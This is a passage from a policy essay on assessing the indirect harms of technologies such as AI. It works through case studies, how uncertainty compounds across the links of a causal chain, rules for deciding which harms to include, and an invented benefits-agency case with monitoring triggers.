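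Some patients may lose a benefit on days when doctors work without AI. The loss is probably small for patients of the most experienced doctors, since *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, another randomised trial, found no added benefit from AI for those doctors. Trainees could take part of the test on recorded videos, with no risk to patients, although this wouldn't test whether they move the camera well enough to see behind every fold.

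A chatbot company could ask a random half of its willing regular users to stop using the chatbot for a month, then compare the two halves' loneliness and contact with friends. The first few days would be hard to interpret, because people also feel worse when they lose something that was good for them. Whether they had gone back to friends by the end of the month would be more informative. The trial would probably understate the problem, because the most dependent users would be the least likely to volunteer. The company should not cut off anyone who relies on the chatbot in a crisis.

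Both kinds of test work much better with measurements from before people started using the tool. The Polish centres had these measurements because they already recorded what their doctors found. If they had started counting only after the software arrived, they would have seen 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and had no reason to suspect a loss.

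## What the cases have in common and how an assessment could use them

Few of the other cases had records as good as those of the Polish centres. The table below compares the cases by the number of links between the act and the harm, among other things. That count is rough, because an assessor can split almost any link in two.

| Case | Links | Who decides in between | Delay | Direction predicted? | Size predicted? | Who could prevent it |
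|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA outage | 4 | PHP developers, NSA technicians | 14 weeks | Only that a repair might break something | No | The NSA and the PHP project, in part |
| Iraq's electricity, 1991 | 4 | Almost nobody | Weeks to years | Disputed | No | Coalition planners |
| Hawija air strike | 2 | ISIS, which stored the explosives | Seconds for the blast, years for the rest | Partly: the CIA noted homes nearby | No: planners expected no deaths | The US commander, or the Dutch officer with a veto |
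| Surrey oil wells | 2 | Refiners and motorists, who act predictably | 20 years or more | Yes | Yes, roughly | The company or the council |
| Utah railway | 3 | Oil companies, refiners | Years | Yes | No firm figure | Oil companies and their regulators |
| Lockdowns, 2020 | 1 or 2 | Employers, hospitals, families | Weeks to months | Mostly | Nobody checked | Governments, in part |
| Loans to risky borrowers | 3 | Borrowers, later lenders | Months to years | In models | Only with assumed score changes | The bank |
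| Predictive policing | 3, in a loop | Police officers | Months or longer | In simulations | No | The police force |
| Facebook in Myanmar | 3 | Users, publishers, the army | Years | Yes, by 2015 | No, and still unknown | The army, and Facebook in part |
| Young workers' jobs | 2 | Thousands of employers | Years | Yes | No | No single firm |
| Colonoscopy software | 3 | Doctors | Months to missed growths, years to cancer | Unclear | No | Hospitals |

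People foresaw the direction of a harm far more often than its size. Only the Surrey wells have a usable figure for size, which a council officer calculated for the court case after the council had given permission. The table probably overstates how often people foresaw the direction, because it can't include harms that nobody noticed.

How well a harm can be predicted depends more on whether somebody along the pathway has a real choice than on the number of links. The pathways to a missing junior job and to an oil well's emissions each have two links, yet nobody can put a reliable figure on the jobs. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, found a similar pattern in about forty years of attempts to manage environmental and safety risks. Regulators did best with harms that arise from known flows of material or energy, even when the technology was new, because the same chemistry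 still applied to its exhaust. They struggled when the harm depended on how people responded. Parson argues that these cases are hard because human reactions are difficult to predict and because the place to intervene moves from the technology to its many users.

The table supports the point about prediction better than the point about intervention. A hospital, a bank or a police force can change its own practice quite easily once it knows about a problem. Intervention is hardest in Myanmar and in the labour market, where thousands or millions of people act separately. Iraq is a different kind of exception, because hardly anyone along that pathway had a choice, yet planners had no estimate of the deaths.

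### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose an assessor estimates a harm by multiplying three numbers, one for each link, and each could plausibly be half or twice the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each error follows a bell curve. The combined factor F then comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

ln F = √((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.73 × 0.693 ≈ 1.20, so F ≈ 3.3

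An estimate of 100 cases therefore means between about 30 and 330. The factor is well below 2 × 2 × 2 because independent errors partly cancel out. If all three errors are in the same direction, the factor is the full 8 and the range is about 12 to 800. Errors tend to be in the same direction when an assessor takes all three numbers from the same unusual city, or when the project's sponsor chose each of them.

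Assuming an error of a factor of two per link isn't pessimistic. The typical environmental forecast in Buckley's Australian audit was off by about that much, and many of those forecasts concerned physical effects.

An assessor can use the same formula to see where more research would help. If one link is uncertain by a factor of ten and the other two by a factor of two, the combined factor is about 12. Eliminating the uncertainty in the other two links would reduce it only to 10, while narrowing the most uncertain link to a factor of two would reduce it to 3.3. An assessor with a small budget should spend nearly all of it on the most uncertain link, which will usually be how people respond.

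These ranges are so wide that some harms may not belong in an assessment. The cases suggest four rules for deciding which to include.

### Count what the assessor controls

A duty does the most good when whoever holds it can act on it. A benefits office can't set rents, and a software supplier can't decide who gets a council flat. If each assessor covers only what it can change, the assessment stays short, an auditor can check it, and nobody takes the blame for someone else's decision. Kavanaugh's reasoning in *Seven County* comes close to this rule, and Lord Sales's dissent in *Finch* adds that the national government is already responsible for the wider questions.

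Everyone along a chain can apply the rule honestly and still leave the harm to someone else. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe such an "accountability gap" in AI's supply chain, where each firm can claim that the most serious damage falls outside its responsibility. A climate policy expert told them that technology companies promise to become climate neutral but leave their services to oil and gas producers out of the calculation.

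A defender of the rule can reply that a company always controls its own actions. A firm that sells AI to an oil company may have no say over the drilling, but it can decline the contract. Lord Leggatt used "control" in much this way about the Surrey oil. This reply closes the gap, but nearly everything that follows from a sale now counts. The rule therefore loses its main attraction, which was that it gave the assessor a place to stop. This makes control a poor guide to which harms to list, though it is still a good guide to who should act on them.

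### Count what is foreseeable and can be estimated

The evidence rule in *Finch* and the duty on military commanders both cover only harms that can be predicted from what is known. Readers have more reason to trust an assessment that leaves out guesswork. The list of harms to assess also grows as evidence accumulates, without any change in the law.

But the rule favours harms that somebody has already measured, and judging by the table, harms that arise from people's choices mostly haven't been. The rule also gives a company a reason not to look for harms. Parson proposes letting assessors explore pathways they can't yet prove. They would ask how people might want to use a new capability, set out the routes by which it could do harm, and put bounds on each, without having to meet a scientific paper's standard of proof. An assessment could then include some harms by stating their direction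 without giving a number.

Indirect effects are hard to anticipate. In August 2024, a group of people from technology, academia, philanthropy and the arts spent two and a half days in Hawaii discussing those of AI. According to Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I*, they could readily trace the distant consequences of air conditioning, washing machines and GPS in hindsight, but kept returning to immediate effects when they discussed AI. Their discussions still produced some specific ideas, such as a shortage of future experts once AI does the work that trainees used to learn from, but did not indicate how large any effect would be. An exercise like this can add to the list of pathways to check, but someone still has to check them.

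### Forecast little, but monitor and reverse

If forecasts are this poor, an organisation might do better to launch carefully, watch what happens and undo its mistakes. The best-known obstacle is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, people, firms and institutions have arranged themselves around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

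*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that lawmaking is structurally slower than technical change, so many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely deployed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, however, that Collingridge himself thought the dilemma could be overcome.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and choosing technologies in which people can discover an error quickly, correct it cheaply and lose little in the meantime. He considered large nuclear plants, irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks poor choices because they take years to build and tie up a great deal of money before anybody learns whether they were a good idea. However, a more flexible design made of many small units may cost more to run than one large unit.

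This approach suits software less well than it seems to, because a company can restore last week's version in minutes but the organisation around the software changes back much more slowly. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what a public service may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring systems, rebuild the models it has adapted, and retrain its staff. A recycling expert told Schön and colleagues that plants may keep an underperforming sorting robot for longer to justify having bought it.

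Tran distinguishes two conditions that people easily confuse. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists after the commitment. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the power to order a correction. An agency can lack either condition even if its monitoring is excellent.

The main objection is that some harms are complete before an indicator moves. A family that lost its flat in the spring does not get it back when its payment is restored. Parson makes a related point about cars, whose pollution regulators began to control only after millions were on the road. He counts pollution control as a success overall, but only because the environment could withstand the delay.

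A staged launch strengthens the case for monitoring by limiting how many people an early mistake reaches, but it helps much less when a harm takes ten years to appear than when it appears within weeks. Monitoring also requires a little forecasting, because an assessor has to suspect a harm before choosing an indicator for it, and has to know which harms are irreversible. Irreversible harms deserve at least a rough estimate before launch.

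### Move the question up to a sector or a country

The total harm sometimes cannot be seen from one site or one company. A planner looking at one Iraqi power station could not see the loss of 85% of the country's capacity, and an AI developer cannot work out from its own records how many beginners an industry has stopped hiring. Environmental law addresses this problem through strategic environmental assessment, which examines a whole plan or programme, such as a region's transport plan, instead of a single project such as one road. The EU's Directive 2001/42 requires such an assessment before authorities adopt certain plans (Krämer, 2019).

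The British version, *The Environmental Assessment of Plans and Programmes Regulations 2004* (2004), requires much of what AI assessments leave out. The report must cover short-, medium- and long-term effects, including secondary, cumulative and "synergistic" ones. Effects are synergistic when together they do more than the sum of each alone. The report must also describe how the environment would probably develop without the plan (the counterfactual), what the authority will monitor afterwards, and any difficulties in compiling the information.

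The study by Schön and colleagues, which the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik published in December 2025, shows what a sector-wide view of AI could look like. It is an expert assessment, not a legal one, and covers environmental harm caused by AI's effects on the rest of the economy, beyond the electricity and water that data centres use. Its framework has three levels. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power and weak rules, allow amplifying mechanisms to operate, and these mechanisms produce observable impacts.

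One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel a courier uses per parcel by 20%. Total fuel use falls only if the number of parcels grows by less than 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The firm that sells the planning software doesn't know how many parcels the courier delivers. The courier does, but it can't tell new orders from those it took from a competitor. Only a study of the whole delivery industry could separate the two.

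Schön and colleagues warn that rebound effects can cancel the whole saving from an efficiency gain. In their example, Meta made its AI more efficient, but its electricity demand for AI kept rising as engineers found new uses. Demand for AI was growing anyway, so the example doesn't show that efficiency caused the entire increase. The evidence is better for cars. Parson cites a review in which the rebound cancelled up to a third of the fuel savings. A partial rebound seems the safer default assumption for an assessor with no data on the industry in question.

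The study has no figures for most of the harms it describes. It is based on a narrative review of the literature and six interviews, two for each of its three case studies, and Schön and colleagues say the interviews are illustrations. Like the workshop in Hawaii, it therefore offers pathways and directions, but it draws on far more literature. Its main recommendation also fits awkwardly with its argument. Schön and colleagues stress that these harms are hard to attribute to one model or company, yet they want a mandatory assessment of systemic risk before each model release or large deployment. To comply, a developer would need a sector-wide total that does not yet exist.

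The usual complaint about strategic assessment is that it changes little. *Learning Support Mechanisms in SEA* notes that the directive requires authorities only to take the findings "into account" while they prepare the plan. *REFIT of the SEA Directive* reports that the EU's own evaluation judged the directive fit for purpose but found its scope unclear and the timing of assessments a common difficulty. EPA's *Second Review of Strategic Environmental Assessment Effectiveness in Ireland* says that how far findings inform decisions is "not fully understood". AI presents a further problem. Most of it spreads through private purchases, so there is no plan for a government to assess.

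A sector study has more effect if later assessments have to use it. The British regulations already treat a plan as more significant when it sets the framework for individual projects. A labour ministry could estimate the fall in junior hiring across accountancy once a year, and each large supplier could then start from that figure instead of reporting an effect close to zero. This wouldn't force anyone to act on the total, but five separate assessments would no longer miss it.

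An assessor can combine these rules. It is best to list the harms that are foreseeable and to make whoever has control responsible for acting on them. When the direction of a harm is plausible but its size can't be credibly estimated, monitoring has to replace a forecast. Cumulative harms need a figure from someone with information about the whole sector.

### An invented case: a benefits agency closes its counters

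The following agency and all its numbers are invented. It has 40 local offices, 300 counter staff and 200,000 claims a year. About 20,000 claimants a year come to a counter for help. The agency plans to close the counters and have an AI agent, bought from a supplier, guide people through their claims by phone and online. The act under assessment is the closure together with the switch to the AI agent, and the counterfactual is keeping the counters open.

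In one pathway, some people can't complete a claim with the agent, some of them abandon money they are entitled to, and some of those fall behind with the rent.

| Link | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter users who can't complete a claim with the agent | 20% of 20,000, or 4,000 | A two-week trial with volunteers |
| Of these, people who abandon a valid claim | 25%, or 1,000 | Records from one earlier office closure |
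| Of these, households in serious rent arrears within a year | 20%, or 200 | A housing charity's survey |

Each number could be out by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the agency should expect between 60 and 660 more households in arrears each year. But they may well not be, because volunteers are probably more confident than other claimants. If the agency has underestimated how much people struggle, more of them will fail with the agent, more will give up, and more will have no savings to fall back on. In the worst case, the range is 25 to 1,600. The agency should publish 60 to 660 and say that the true range is probably wider.

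The agent will also help some people. It works at night, and claimants who were ashamed to queue at a counter may prefer it. If it brought in six extra claims for every thousand it handles from people who never used a counter, the agency's total number of claims would stay level while 1,000 of its most vulnerable claimants dropped out. The agency therefore has to track former counter users separately.

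In the other pathway, the agency loses staff expertise. Most counter staff leave, and those who remain handle fewer cases themselves. After a while nobody notices when the agent misreads an unusual claim, and wrong decisions stand for longer. The loss through departures is certain because it is in the agency's own staffing plan. It is much less clear whether the remaining staff lose skill. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, a very different task, where detection without AI fell in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian or Japanese ones. The agency has no data on the link from lost skill to wrong decisions, so it should state the direction of the effect without estimating its size.

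The agency, its supplier and the government share responsibility for these harms. The agency decides whether a counter closes, so it is responsible for abandoned claims. Only the supplier can see which question people hang up at, so the contract should require it to report this and fix the worst points. If the tax office and the housing service are closing their counters too, the government has to assess the combined effect. Losing all three may do more damage than the sum of the three separate estimates, because people who lose one counter often ask for help at another.

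*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes that engineers turn each value into an indicator with a fixed limit, and that a breach should trigger escalation or a return to the earlier arrangement. The agency could apply this idea.

| | Claimants give up | Staff expertise disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60 to 660 more households in arrears a year | Worse, size unknown |
| Who acts | The agency, with data from the supplier | The agency; the government if other services do the same |
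| Indicator | Share of former counter users who start a claim and don't finish it | Share of test cases that staff decide correctly without the agent |
| Comparison | Ten offices, chosen at random, that keep their counters for a year | Staff in the same ten offices |
| Trigger | A gap of 3 percentage points in any quarter | A gap of 5 percentage points in any quarter |
| Way back | Reopen counters within four weeks and contact everyone who gave up | Return a fifth of cases to staff |

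The 3-point trigger is realistic. In a quarter, the 30 offices that switch would have about 3,750 former counter users and the ten comparison offices about 1,250. If one in ten normally leaves a claim unfinished, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2 points in only about one quarter in twenty. The forecast implies a gap of 5 points, since 1,000 is 5% of 20,000. Offices differ in other ways, which adds some noise, and claimants may travel from a closed counter to an open one, so the comparison offices shouldn't be close to the offices that switch. The agency also has to fix the definition of an unfinished claim before launch, because someone under pressure may otherwise record these claims as "completed enquiries".

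An early indicator improves the forecast as well. If the agency finds a 5-point gap after one quarter, it has measured the first two links together, and only the step from an abandoned claim to arrears remains uncertain. The forecast range then narrows from 60–660 households to roughly 100–400. Most of those households will not yet be in serious arrears, so a phone call can still help them.

Both pathways affect the agency's ability to reverse the closures. Suppose it takes a year to train a counter officer. If the agency closes all 40 counters at once and dismisses most of the staff, it can detect the harm in three months but can't reopen for a year. If it keeps ten offices open, with their 75 staff, and retains 60 people from the others for difficult cases, it has 135 experienced officers, enough to run every counter at nearly half its old capacity. If all officers earn about the same,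 the agency would still pay 45% of its old wage bill for counter staff. An official who isn't running the project should decide whether to reopen, because a project manager whose success depends on closing counters has an incentive to delay.
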